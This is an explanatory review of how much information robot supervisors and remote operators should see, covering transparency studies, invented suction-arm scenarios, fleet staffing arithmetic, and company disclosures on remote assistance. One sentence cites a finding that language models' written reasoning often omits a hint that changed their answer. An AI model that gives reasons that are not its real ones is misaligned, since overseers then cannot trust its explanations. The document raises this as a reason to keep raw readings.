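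Complex traffic reduced navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension. Transparency offset the loss of awareness, as navigators who saw more detail understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. But complex situations may also leave the least time to read that detail. The researchers warn developers to be careful with such displays in time-critical work.

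The display may have added no workload because of how it was designed. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the project observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then refined the display in workshops with five. A display built from whatever data the robot happens to log might do worse with the same number of items.

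### When extra detail stops people checking

People can respond quickly to a display that is hard to understand. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around possible trouble. The researchers compared three levels of transparency. The higher levels gave access to the agent's reasoning, and one of them included information that turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers looked for complacency, such as accepting a wrong suggestion.

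In the first experiment, people got information about their current route but not about the suggested detour. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again, lowered their performance and left their trust less well matched to the agent's reliability.

In the second experiment, people got information about both routes. The agent's reasoning then made little difference to complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes for themselves. The ambiguous information still seemed to do harm, because performance fell and people decided faster. The faster decisions would have looked like an improvement if response time had been the only measure.

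Suppose the arm's screen shows "seal 62%" without explaining whether that is the chance that the seal is leaking or that it is sound. A supervisor in a hurry may ignore the number and accept whatever the robot proposes. She would respond quickly, but the extra item would have made her decision worse.

In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues also found that individual differences markedly affected performance, awareness and complacency. The amount of detail that suits one supervisor may therefore be too much or too little for another.

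### Five views of a route planner

The experiment with the most levels comes from Delft. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) arranged the workings of route-planning software into six levels of detail. Zou dropped the lowest, which showed only the finished route, because people in trial runs struggled to complete all six in time.

Forty university staff and students without in-depth knowledge of such software studied the remaining five levels. Half worked with a planner that searches a grid, and half with one that tries random points. At every level, they could add or remove obstacles and watch the route change, and they answered the same eight questions about how the planner works. The table shows the average share of correct answers and average time for each level.

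| What each level added | Grid planner: correct | Grid planner: time | Random planner: correct | Random planner: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limits of the search area | 32% | 12.9 min | 47% | 12.8 min |
| 2: The grid or the random points | 42% | 8.8 min | 53% | 10.2 min |
| 3: The points explored | 44% | 9.2 min | 57% | 9.3 min |
| 4: The tree of routes tried | 49% | 8.2 min | 61% | 8.9 min |
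| 5: An animation of the search | 54% | 7.9 min | 63% | 11.2 min |

Accuracy rose at every step, and the difference between the first and last levels was significant for both planners. The falling times are less informative because everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions each time, so people had already worked out some of the answers by the later levels. Practice may also explain part of the gain in accuracy.

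People took longer with the random planner at level 5, even though practice should have made them faster. Zou suggests that they needed time to follow the planner's random growth and rewiring of the tree. But the differences in time between levels were not significant for this planner, so the increase may be due to chance.

More detail also lowered scores on some questions, which the averages don't show. Level 4 was the first to draw the search tree, the branching set of routes that the planner has tried. Of the 20 people with the grid planner, 12 correctly answered a question about the tree at level 3 and 18 did at level 4. But correct answers to a question about the explored points fell from six to one. The display marked each point by coloring a whole grid square, which misled people into thinking that the planner explored regions.

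People's confidence rose with each level whether their answers were right or wrong, so self-ratings can mislead here as they can with awareness.

Some of the detail was also redundant. Zou suggests that designers could remove levels 2 and 3 once the display shows the tree, because the tree already contains most of their information. Removing repeated detail can sometimes make a screen less dense without losing information.

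The experiment did not measure workload. It also gave people up to an hour, so it can't show what they would have understood in 18 seconds. In a later experiment with moving drone traffic and time pressure, Zou found that the most useful item was the point at which a drone and a crewed aircraft would come closest. The operator can tell from it whether she has to act, although it contains no information about how the planner works.

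### Rings, shading and paths

Wang found a different pattern with four ways of showing where a lost hiker might be. Twenty-five students assigned four search teams to areas on a map, in up to five rounds, with the help of a model that simulated the person's movements. From least to most detailed, the displays were:

- Rings: four circles around the starting point, each labeled with the probability that the person was inside it.
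- Shaded areas: each search area colored according to its probability.
- Heat map: probabilities colored continuously across the map, including differences within a search area.
- Paths: lines for the individual routes that the model had simulated.

The students rated the model's transparency on a seven-point scale. The median rating rose from 3.5 with the rings to 5.5 with the shaded areas and 5.8 with the heat map, then fell to 5 with the paths, a significant drop (p = 0.003). A round of assignments took about the same time with each of the first three displays, but about a third longer with the paths than with the heat map.

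The students tended to find the person in fewer rounds with the paths than with the rings, but the difference was not significant at the study's corrected threshold of 0.008 (p = 0.015). Wang therefore overstates the result in describing the paths as giving the highest accuracy.

The students were no faster with the rings, the sparsest display, than with the shaded areas, and they reported a higher workload with the rings. The shaded areas matched the choice the students had to make, whereas the rings left them to work out how probable each area was. The green light on the arm's handover-only screen could have the same drawback if the supervisor has to work out from the camera image what a line of text could have stated.

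### Why the results differ

The added detail's relevance to the decision seems to matter most. Mercado's participants had to notice when a plan was wrong, and a fuller account of the plan presumably helped them do that. The aviators' extra display described the assistant rather than the jobs they were scored on. The arm's supervisor needs to know that the seal is leaking, but the routes the planner rejected won't help her choose between "resume" and "lower".

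The form of the detail matters too. Wang cites research in which people generally needed more time and effort for text than for graphics, and the track robot's longer messages also raised workload. But a graphic is only quick to read if it reduces how much the viewer has to work out. The heat map and the paths came from the same model, but the heat map had already added up the simulated routes, while students who saw the paths had to judge by eye where the lines were thickest.

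Display placement may explain some of the remaining differences. Wang's displays lay on top of the map the students were already using, and the navigators' main task was to interpret the system. The aviators had to look away from their other jobs to read about the assistant, and the nuclear operators with separate displays had to look away from the plant. None of these experiments varied placement alone, so its effect remains uncertain.

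Time pressure changes how a dense display affects performance. People who can take as long as they like will read the whole display, so they respond more slowly. If a light goes out after five seconds, they can't take longer, so they miss some lights instead. Researchers who find no increase in response time may therefore have overlooked a loss of accuracy or attention, and those who find no loss of accuracy may have given people plenty of time.

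### Finding the limit for one screen

These experiments can't be combined into a single limit, such as "no more than 12 items", because they define levels of detail differently. In one experiment a new level adds the agent's reasoning, and in another it adds an animation. The best level also varies within a single project. Wang's second study compared three displays, and the most detailed got the highest transparency ratings, without the drop seen at the highest level of detail in the first study.

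A team can still find the limit for its own screen by building several versions, each with one more layer of detail, and testing them on people who will do the job. Each person should see the versions in a different order, so that practice doesn't favor the densest one. The robot's proposal should be wrong in some trials, or a supervisor who approves everything will get a perfect score. In some trials, a person should also walk up to the load, to test whether the supervisor is still watching the scene.

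The team would then plot accuracy and response time against the level of detail. The table shows invented results for the suction arm, with 200 trials of each version.

| What the screen shows at the request | Correct choice | Median time to choose | Correct choice within 18 s | Noticed the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Proposed action and time left | 70% | 6 s | 69% | 90% |
| B: A, plus the reason for the stop | 84% | 8 s | 82% | 89% |
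| C: B, plus suction and pump curves | 91% | 11 s | 85% | 84% |
| D: C, plus the rejected routes | 92% | 15 s | 66% | 71% |

Choices are most accurate with version D and fastest with version A. The fourth column combines accuracy and speed by counting only the correct choices made in time, and C scores highest on it. The median time can't replace this column, because with version D the median is comfortably below 18 seconds, yet more than a quarter of the correct choices come too late.

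Version C's three-point lead over B could easily be chance, because with 200 independent trials of each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points. The team would need roughly 1,200 trials of each version for a three-point lead to reach twice its standard error. The 19-point drop from C to D is large enough to establish with 200 trials of each.

The team may be able to choose between B and C using the last column. If the housing could fall on someone, the team might prefer B, because supervisors using it noticed the approaching person slightly more often. That five-point difference is also uncertain, so the team could run more trials of just these two versions.

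The result would apply only to this arm and this time budget. With a mechanical clamp instead of the suction cup, C or D might be best. Training could also move the limit, since Zou expects operators to need less transparency as they gain expertise.

The team should run the test once with the screen visible throughout the lift and once with it appearing only at the handover request. Supervisors who see the curves from the start may be able to use version C as quickly as others use version B.

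## Do designs between the two extremes do better?

Intermediate designs can do better, but each works only under certain conditions. A supervisor who has to request detail must ask at the right time, and a signal triggered by a threshold needs that threshold to be set correctly. The usefulness of a display that changes with the stage of the job depends on how accurately the robot identifies that stage. Explanations given before the job help only if they cover what later goes wrong.

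### Detail on request

With on-demand transparency, the screen shows little until the supervisor asks for more. She might tap the arm to see why it has slowed, then tap again for the suction curve. Only the information she chooses to read takes up her attention, and she can get it without waiting for a takeover request.

In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) had people work with an agent in a simulation of several vehicles. In one version people had to step through the agent's explanation in a set order, and in the other they could request the information they needed. They trusted the system more when they could choose, and performance and usability were at least as good, sometimes better.

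A rough calculation shows why letting the supervisor choose what to read might help. Suppose the arm's explanation has five screens that take three seconds each to read, and she needs the fourth. In a fixed order, she finishes reading it after 12 seconds. If she can pick any screen from a menu in two seconds, she finishes after five. But if she picks two wrong screens first, she needs 15 seconds, so the menu is faster only when she has a fair idea of what she is looking for.

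The experiment is therefore evidence about how people should navigate an explanation once they want one. It doesn't compare detail given on request with detail that is always visible or that appears at a takeover. The gain in trust is a benefit only if the system deserved that trust.

Knowing when to ask is the harder problem. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, points out that people seek an explanation when another's behavior doesn't fit their own understanding of the situation. A supervisor who wrongly believes she understands the robot has no reason to ask. If the arm's seal starts to leak at twenty seconds and she sees only a green light, nothing prompts her to ask about it.

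People may also overestimate how well they would notice trouble, as the Iowa drivers did after the silent failures. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, warn that letting people control transparency could make badly calibrated trust worse. A supervisor who trusts the arm too much would ask least often and so have the fewest chances to discover her mistake. One who distrusts it might keep asking and lose the time the robot was supposed to save.

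A designer could give the supervisor a reason to ask for the detail, such as a small mark on the screen when something has changed since she last opened it. But the designer then has to decide how big a change should trigger the mark.

### Help outside a tolerance band

A threshold-triggered design stays quiet while a measurement is within limits and responds when it goes outside them. The main difficulty is setting those limits. Some of the most direct evidence on such designs comes from steering assistance, where the system applies a force to the wheel.

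De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, made the case for limiting support in this way. They were criticizing systems that continuously push on the steering wheel or gas pedal while a person drives. They accept that these forces make routine driving more accurate and less demanding. What worries them is the moment when the forces stop or are wrong. They found little research on that in cars, so they turned to experiments on how people learn movements:

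- People reached for a target while a device pushed their hand sideways, and learned to move straight in spite of it. When the device unexpectedly stopped pushing, their hands veered the opposite way.
- People learned to move a lever to a target position without seeing it. For one group, a physical block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of practice trials. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 16% as practice went on. Without the block, the first group was less accurate, especially after a night's sleep.
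- Learner drivers felt their seat vibrate either when they were more than half a meter from the center of the lane or when they were closer than that. Those who felt it when they were off course kept to the center better, both during practice and afterwards without the vibration.

De Winter and Dodou conclude that drivers should get supplementary information only when their driving goes outside acceptable limits. This support automatically becomes less frequent as a driver improves, and it leaves the driver to pick up cues from the road the rest of the time. The seat experiment supports this conclusion less directly than the other two experiments do, because neither of its groups had continuous guidance.

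Thirty-two people have since driven a simulator with both kinds of steering support. The car kept to 100 km/h on an empty, winding road while they steered and pressed a button whenever a red square appeared. They drove for about seven minutes under each of five conditions. The band version pushed the wheel only when the car was predicted to be more than 50 cm from the center of the lane. The "band with return" started at the same point but kept pushing until the predicted distance was within 10 cm. Two continuous versions, one twice as strong as the other, guided the driver all the time. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a curve.

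| Guidance | Average distance from center | Largest distance in a curve, guidance on | Largest distance in a similar curve, after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 cm | 44.4 cm | 45.8 cm |
| Band | 21.2 cm | 42.0 cm | 46.1 cm |
| Band with return | 18.5 cm | 36.7 cm | 47.6 cm |
| Continuous | 16.3 cm | 33.7 cm | 56.3 cm |
| Strong continuous | 14.4 cm | 26.5 cm | 68.1 cm |

Continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the center while it was working. Drivers also preferred the gentler continuous version to the plain band and responded slightly faster to the red squares with it (0.61 seconds versus 0.63). All four kinds of guidance were about equally good at preventing big errors, which is the purpose of a band.

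After the shutdown, the order reversed. Drivers who had just lost the strong guidance strayed further than those who had driven with a band or without help. Drivers who had lost the gentler guidance also tended to stray further, but on this measure only the strong guidance differed reliably from unguided driving.

The researchers considered these aftereffects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. After losing the strong version, drivers came no closer on average than 3.7 seconds from crossing a line, whereas earlier in the drive, unguided drivers had come within 2.4 seconds. But the first figure covers about 14 seconds of driving and the second more than six minutes, which allowed more chances for a close call. Over the same stretch of road as the shutdown, unguided drivers had 5.2 seconds to spare, so by that comparison, losing the strong guidance left people worse off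 than never having had it.

Drivers usually noticed when the continuous guidance stopped, but most didn't notice when the bands stopped working. They couldn't have, because they spent so little time outside the limits (2.8% of the drive for the plain band) that the system felt the same whether or not it was working.

A robot's screen can have the same fault. If the arm's pump sensor fails, a threshold alert based on it may never appear, and the screen will look the same as it does during a good lift. A live pump reading would freeze or disappear, which the supervisor could notice.

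### Why a pump curve is not a steering force

Information probably doesn't produce the same aftereffects. When the continuous guidance stopped, drivers who had been pushing against it tended to swerve toward the inside of the curve, presumably because their hands were still pushing. A pump curve exerts no force that a supervisor's muscles could get used to and, unlike the steering guidance, it doesn't have to disappear at the takeover.

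But the good results for continuous guidance don't apply to the arm either. A driver can feel a push on the wheel without looking away from the road. The arm's supervisor has to look at the pump curve each time she wants to use it, which can take her attention from the load or her other work.

Drivers and supervisors also differ in how much they practice between interventions. A driver with band guidance steers by herself nearly all the time, so she keeps practicing the skill she will need if the guidance fails. A supervisor whose screen shows nothing until a threshold is crossed gets no such practice. De Winter and Dodou's main reason for preferring support as needed, that it protects people's skill, therefore doesn't apply to her unless she sometimes does a lift by hand.

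Supervisors may still come to depend somewhat on the information they are given. The guidance hypothesis, which underlies their argument, holds that extra feedback helps people while they have it but makes them perform worse once it is gone. It applies to visual feedback as well as forces. A supervisor who always reads "seal leaking" on the screen might never learn to recognize a leak from the suction curve, which would make her less able to catch a wrong diagnosis. Her trainers could guard against this by leaving the diagnosis off the screen in some practice lifts.

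The threshold matters in the same way for both. Suppose, in an invented example, that the seal leaks in five of every 1,000 lifts. A signal set at 80% of full pump speed might catch all five leaks 25 seconds before the takeover request. But it might also go off in 50 lifts with a sound seal, perhaps because the housing has a rough surface, so only five of the 55 signals, or 9%, would mean a leak. Raising the threshold to 90% might cut the false signals to five, making half of all signals real, but leave only eight seconds before the request. Because leaks are rare, a designer can't get both early notice and few false signals from this one reading.

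Some drivers also found the plain band's switching on and off annoying and hard to interpret, but a designer can fix this fault more easily. An amber warning on the arm's screen would also flicker if the pump speed hovered around the threshold. The designer could use the idea behind the band with return, so that the warning comes on at 80% and clears only when the speed falls below 70%.

### A display that changes with the stage of the job

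A stage-dependent display changes what it shows as events unfold, instead of waiting for a single limit to be reached. Fang You, Huijun Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Transparency Design Based on Shared Situation Awareness in Semi-Automatic Driving*, tested this kind of display with 16 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at about 30 km/h in the middle of three lanes. Another car approached from behind on the left, driving on the lane line, and then overtook it.

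The first of three displays colored the other car's icon red and kept it red. The second changed the icon from red to yellow to gray as the other car sped away. The third added a yellow patch that signaled the other car before it came into view.

| Average score | Constant red | Changing color | Changing color and early patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness (SAGAT) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usability | 5.73 | 6.02 | 6.15 |
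| Workload | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.54 |

Fang You and colleagues conclude that designing for more stages of situation awareness significantly improves usability, but the significant difference they report is only in ratings of how helpful the information was. Those ratings were higher for the third display than for the first (p = 0.017). They describe the usability scale as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree", which would make the third display the worst. Twelve of the 16 people said they preferred that display, so 7 probably meant "strongly agree".

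Awareness was nearly the same with all three displays. Workload was slightly higher with the third, and the researchers suggest the added information may be why. Participants said that a color change attracted their attention, while an icon that never changed would have to be watched. The experiment couldn't test that claim properly, because a sound marked the start of each task and people were already watching when the other car arrived. It also never required anyone to take over. The yellow patch gave both earlier notice and more detail, so it is unclear whether people found the timing or the detail helpful.

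For the suction arm, a stage-dependent screen could show the state of the grip during the lift, the route and anyone nearby during the swing, and the shelf or bench while the arm lowers its load. The screen would stay sparse but still show what matters most at each stage.

Showing only the information for the current stage can leave out what the supervisor needs when something goes wrong, though. If the arm stalls mid-swing, the supervisor immediately needs to know whether the shelf is clear, which the screen would normally show only during lowering. The robot can also misidentify the stage. If it registers the housing as released when it hasn't been, the screen will switch to the empty-gripper display while 18 kilograms are still hanging in the air. The grip reading should therefore stay on the screen at every stage.

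### Explaining before and after

Displaced transparency moves much of the explanation outside the task. The supervisor learns in a briefing beforehand how the robot will behave, and in a debriefing afterwards why it behaved as it did.

Miller argues for it by pointing out that people often use automation because they have too much to do. Reading about what the robot is doing takes attention, so its supervisor would save no work if it shared everything. She also has the least attention to spare in the busy moments when an explanation would be most useful. In some jobs the robot can't send an explanation then, because an enemy is jamming its radio or it is too far away in space.

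Human teams deal with this by planning together and reviewing afterwards, and Miller thinks people and robots could do the same. In his example of a reconnaissance mission, the supervisor and the robot agree that the robot will spend an hour traveling to an area and an hour searching it. If it finds a target, it will monitor the target for an hour, and otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor knows without any message that the robot should be traveling, why, and what it will do next. Those are the three kinds of information in the SAT model. If the robot reports only "monitoring" after two hours, the supervisor can also infer that it has found a target.

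A briefing could shorten the arm's takeover request in the same way. The supervisor might learn at the start of her shift that the arm will stop and propose the nearest clear shelf if its grip weakens and it can't reach the bench. The 40-word message could then shrink to "Grip failing, lower to shelf", cutting the reading time from ten seconds to little more than one, though she would still have to check the shelf.

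Miller supports the idea with research on people rather than robots. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis of 46 samples (2,136 participants), debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. That makes a debriefing worth trying, but a robot may explain its reasoning much less well than a human colleague, who can answer questions about what she was thinking.

The agreed plan is least useful when something happens that nobody planned for. Miller accepts that plans go wrong and that the supervisor can't tell when this happens without communication. He argues that planning still helps, because people who share a plan need to communicate less to understand a surprise. If the reconnaissance robot reports a fuel leak, its supervisor already knows from the plan roughly where the robot is and how far it has to travel home.

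This works only if the robot detects the leak and can report it. If the robot crashed after ten minutes, the supervisor would still be confident at minute 45, because of the plan, that it was on its way. She would be making much the same mistake as a supervisor who trusts an old look at the screen.

A briefing can mislead more subtly when the robot does send a request. Suppose the supervisor has learned that the arm stops when its seal leaks, but this time it has stopped because a cable has snagged on the housing. She may assume a leak and lower the load, pulling the cable tight. To avoid that, she needs information about this particular stop, which no briefing could have contained. She also has to remember the briefing, which gets harder if takeovers are months apart. The debriefing comes too late to help with this load, though it may help the next time a cable snags.

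Miller had not tested his proposal when he set it out. In 2022, Barber and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied transparency during tasks but had not evaluated its effects in the other phases. They proposed an experiment on defending against small drones, in which automation suggests what to do about each drone. Four groups would each go without transparency in a different phase: training, the briefing, the task or the debriefing. A fifth group would have it in every phase, and a sixth in none. After training, each group would repeat the other phases several times so the researchers could see whether trust and reliance changed with experience.

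The most relevant comparison for a robot's screen is between the group with transparency in every phase and the group that lacks it only during the task. If the two performed equally well, explanations given outside the task might replace live ones. The design can't show whether a briefing alone would be enough, because no group gets only a briefing. It could also make a useful phase look worthless, because if training and the briefing taught people the same thing, leaving out either one would make no difference.

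The 2025 ship-steering experiments offer weak evidence for Miller's view. Students who learned about the aid's rules beforehand followed its wrong advice less often than those in an earlier study, but the aid had also changed.

### A combined screen for the arm

These weaknesses suggest a screen that combines several of the designs. It would always show a few things, signal changes, and show the details at the takeover.

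| Moment | What the supervisor gets |
|---|---|
| 0 s: the lift begins | Load, live pump speed and seconds of grip left, next to the gripper in the camera image |
| 25 s: the pump passes 80% | A short chime, and the pump speed turns amber |
| 50 s: the arm stalls | A takeover request with the words "Lower to shelf. Seal leaking, 30 seconds of grip left", a countdown, a view of the shelf, and the last minute of suction and pump readings |

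The supervisor has 43 seconds before she must start to lower the housing if she responds to the chime, and still has 18 if she ignores it or is too busy. The live pump speed is meant to let her catch failures that the robot misses. It also shows her that the sensor is still working, which a threshold alone can't do.

The rejected routes and other details can stay hidden until the supervisor taps to see them, at a time when the robot can wait. A briefing at the start of the shift would explain what the chime means and when the arm will signal for help. Neither adds anything to the screen during the lift.

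Researchers have tested some of these parts together. The Iowa drivers with the bar and chime had a sparse constant display, a signal on change and a takeover request, and they took over soonest, but their request included no explanation. The experiment with videos on a head-up display combined bars with interruptions, but the researchers didn't measure takeovers. The experiments that tested detail in a takeover request, including the one with colored lanes in the virtual-reality car, didn't combine that detail with a constant display and an earlier signal. None of these experiments combined all three parts of the arm's screen, and all of them used cars.

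The parts might also interfere with each other. The Toronto drivers who had capability bars and a perfectly reliable takeover request seem to have stopped watching for trouble themselves. A dependable chime could likewise lead the arm's supervisor to stop checking the pump speed, so she would miss the leak if the chime failed.

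## How does the answer change for a fleet of robots or an operator new to the scene?

Continuous transparency can help supervisors less as they have more robots to watch. It doesn't help an operator who first sees a robot when it requests a takeover, so that operator depends on the information that comes with the request.

### Three ways to staff a robot

Suppose a warehouse runs 40 of the suction arms. It could put one person in front of each arm, have one person watch all 40, or let the arms work alone and call an operator at a remote center when one stalls.

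| Arrangement | What she may know before the request | What she needs at the request |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one arm | That the pump has been speeding up | The reason for the stop and the proposed action |
| One person, 40 arms | How some of the arms were doing a minute or two ago | The same, plus which arm it is and its last minute of readings |
| An operator called to an arm she has never seen | Nothing about this lift | All of that, plus the load, the surroundings and what anyone has already tried |

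Continuous transparency can't have prepared the remote operator, because it only helps someone who watches the trouble develop. The pump curve may have been on a screen for the full fifty seconds, but she wasn't there to see it. She is also worse off than a supervisor who looked away for a minute but still remembers what the arm was carrying. If someone on site saw the curve climb, he would have to tell her for that to help her.

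A stored history can give her some of what she missed. A graph of the last minute would show whether the suction fell gradually or all at once. A replay of the 50-second lift at ten times normal speed would take five of her 18 seconds, and might show a colleague putting glassware on the shelf. A log could show that another operator had dealt with the same fault that morning. But reviewing any of this takes time that a supervisor on site might not have needed to spend, and a replay can't show what the cameras didn't capture.

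A handover-only design can keep the screen nearly empty during normal operation, but the robot would still have to record every lift from the start, since nobody knows in advance which one will fail.

The history should include raw readings as well as the robot's explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that language models often didn't mention in their written reasoning a hint that had changed their answer, so a robot that runs on a learned policy might also give a reason that isn't the real one.

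### Three seconds per robot

The formula for how often a supervisor's last look is still current, (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT), also works for a fleet. If she looks at ten robots in rotation for three seconds each, she sees each one every 30 seconds. If each robot's state also changes once every 30 seconds on average, rT is 1 and her last look at a given robot is still current 63% of the time.

| Robots | Time between looks at the same robot | Chance that the last state seen is current | Robots she is right about, on average |
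|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 seconds | 86% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 63% | 6.3 |
| 20 | 60 seconds | 43% | 8.6 |
| 40 | 120 seconds | 25% | 9.8 |

Going from 20 robots to 40 hardly changes the last column. For N robots it equals 10 × (1 − e^(−N/10)), which never reaches ten. That limit is the 30 seconds between changes divided by the three seconds per look. If she needed one second per robot, the limit would be 30. It would help even more if the robots changed less often. If each changed once every ten minutes, her knowledge of a fleet of 40 would be current 91% of the time, even at three seconds per look.

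The calculation is a best case because it assumes she does nothing but check robots. Suppose a takeover holds her full attention for two minutes. The chance that even a robot she checked just before it is unchanged afterward is e^(−4), or about 2%, so she more or less has to start checking the fleet again after every takeover.

A screen could instead show which robots have changed, so she doesn't have to check them all. But false alarms add up across a fleet. In the earlier invented example, a signal at 80% of pump speed went off 55 times in 1,000 lifts, and only five of those were leaks. If 40 arms each do 25 lifts an hour, that is 55 chimes an hour, or almost one a minute. Hinss and colleagues recall that the many alarms at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hindered operators trying to control the damage.

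Takeover requests can also overlap. Five leaks an hour mean 40 takeovers in an eight-hour shift. If they come at random and each takes two minutes, another arm will need a takeover during about 15% of them, or six times a shift. The second takeover usually can't be left until the first is finished, because the operator has to act within 18 seconds. With ten arms, this would happen during only about 4% of takeovers. Operators who share requests from all their arms would handle overlaps better than operators who are each assigned their own 40, but the one who answers would often be new to the scene.

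### Several robots, and coming back to one

Researchers have studied people working with several robots, but mostly to compare interfaces, training or levels of autonomy. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, describe three such experiments:

- Operators without an overhead view had to steer a group of robots until they met. People with several hours of training did better, and they did it by giving fewer commands.
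- In a simulated mission to find and put out fires, virtual reality improved awareness and reduced workload compared with conventional screens.
- In a study of human-robot teams, high robot autonomy could reduce people's awareness, which made it hard to regain when they took back control.

The steering result suggests that part of the skill is knowing which robots to leave alone. Neither it nor the other results show how many robots one person can watch.

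The type of robot matters as well as the number. Xu, Yu and colleagues treated the two as separate factors in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (2023). They used an assistant that helps people assign unmanned vehicles, and a system that holds a ship in position. Forty identical arms fail in similar ways, but an operator who switches from an arm to a delivery robot has to change what she looks for as well as where she looks.

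Hinss and colleagues review laboratory tests of task switching, which are the closest evidence on recovering from an interruption. In one test, tired people had particular trouble when they had to remember which task was due without an explicit cue. A fleet screen should therefore mark where the supervisor left off with each robot.

People responded faster after a switch if they had longer to prepare, but preparing and responding together took longer than a quick switch. Early notice is therefore most useful if it comes before the 18-second time budget starts, because any preparation after that uses up part of the 18 seconds.

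### A real robot and a second job

Ruan and colleagues used a real robot in their experiment, which is unusual among studies of what to show a supervisor. Participants sent a small wheeled robot around an outdoor mock disaster site to look for victims. The robot followed a set route by itself, but participants could take over and drive it remotely at any time. Meanwhile, they had to judge whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, which kept drawing their attention away from the robot.

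Each participant did one five-minute trial with a basic screen and one with three added scores. The basic screen showed a map, the camera image and the radiation reading. The scores, each between 0 and 1, rated signs of human activity (such as personal belongings), the radiation risk, and how much noise was disturbing the laser sensor the robot uses to navigate. A warning sounded when a score rose. Ruan and colleagues call such information "high-level semantics", meaning an evaluation of the scene and not just the data.

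| Measure | Result with the scores (14 people) |
|---|---|
| Time to switch between autonomous and manual control | Shorter (p = 0.040) |
| Workload | Lower (p = 0.007) |
| Trust in their own awareness | Higher (p = 0.031) |
| Victims found | No significant difference (p = 0.102) |
| Bringing the robot back in time | No significant difference (p = 0.317) |
| Accuracy on the shapes | No significant difference (p = 0.514) |

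The lower workload is encouraging because the scores gave people more to read. But the researchers tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that the study was exploratory. The strictest common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and none of the three positive results would meet it. The researchers also measured how much people trusted their own awareness, not whether it was accurate.

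The faster switching may have little to do with the scores themselves. The scores came with a sound, and the training had recommended switching to manual control when the situation changed. Some people waited for the three-second sound to finish before they switched, so a shorter sound might have made them faster.

This was also a continuous display with an alert, and no group got the scores only when they were needed. In a fleet, such a display may be most useful for helping the supervisor choose where to look. If each of 40 robots had one score for how much was going on around it, she could start with the robot that scored highest. That would work only if the problem raised the robot's score.

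### Who watches now

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff work. The companies that described it in detail mostly call people in. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the trucking company's specialists respond when a truck asks for help, and that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. The replies from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Motional, which run or develop robotaxis, describe these arrangements:

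| Company | Before a request | At a request |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Agents wait in a shared pool and "do not continuously monitor" any vehicle | An agent gives information or suggests a path, typically within seconds, then returns to the pool |
| Tesla | Operators watch a queue of help requests | An operator advises the car or, as a last resort, drives it at no more than 10 mph |
| Zoox | Staff monitor the fleet but aren't "in the loop" | A tool shows what the car sees and hears, and what it intends to do |
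| Motional | The car handles the driving by itself | The car stops and sends the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent approves or changes |

Motional's arrangement is very close to handover-only information. Zoox's is harder to classify because the company doesn't explain what its staff see while monitoring the fleet.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. An agent who looked at each car for three seconds would take more than two minutes to get back to the first one. Waymo can work with so few agents only because its cars don't rely on anyone watching them. Chinese regulators, by contrast, long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule.

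Calling people in only when they are needed also spares them from watching a screen all day, which matters at a company like Aurora, whose specialists work 12-hour shifts.

1X, which makes a household humanoid robot called NEO, offers remote help from an employee for chores the robot can't yet do. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the owner has to schedule the session and then let the employee in, by voice or by phone. This operator is also new to the scene, but the appointment allows time for a briefing, which could include photographs of the kitchen and a list of what the robot has tried.

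An operator who answers unscheduled calls from such robots might get a lot of them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that another maker's humanoids, Figure's, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, by the company's own count. Independent reviewers haven't checked that result. If a robot called for help each time it failed, an operator would get a call for 44% of the tasks, and the house would be as unfamiliar to her as to the robot.

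### What the companies don't disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven vehicle companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo also keeps its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential, so the 43 above is only a rough average. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and response times, the data needed to compare screens, but its letter doesn't include the results. 1X has not specified which functions of its humanoid robot NEO will work without a person (OODA Loop, *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*).

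It's also unclear from the letters how much history an operator can see. May Mobility, another of the seven, logs every proposal its agents make, but once a session ends it doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to them. It also records agents' screens for training and improvement. An operator called to the same car ten minutes later might therefore be able to find out what the previous one suggested, but not review all the data behind it.

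US rules don't settle the matter either. The senator's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox has a federal exemption that permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements, but the company mentions no requirement to watch continuously in its letter.

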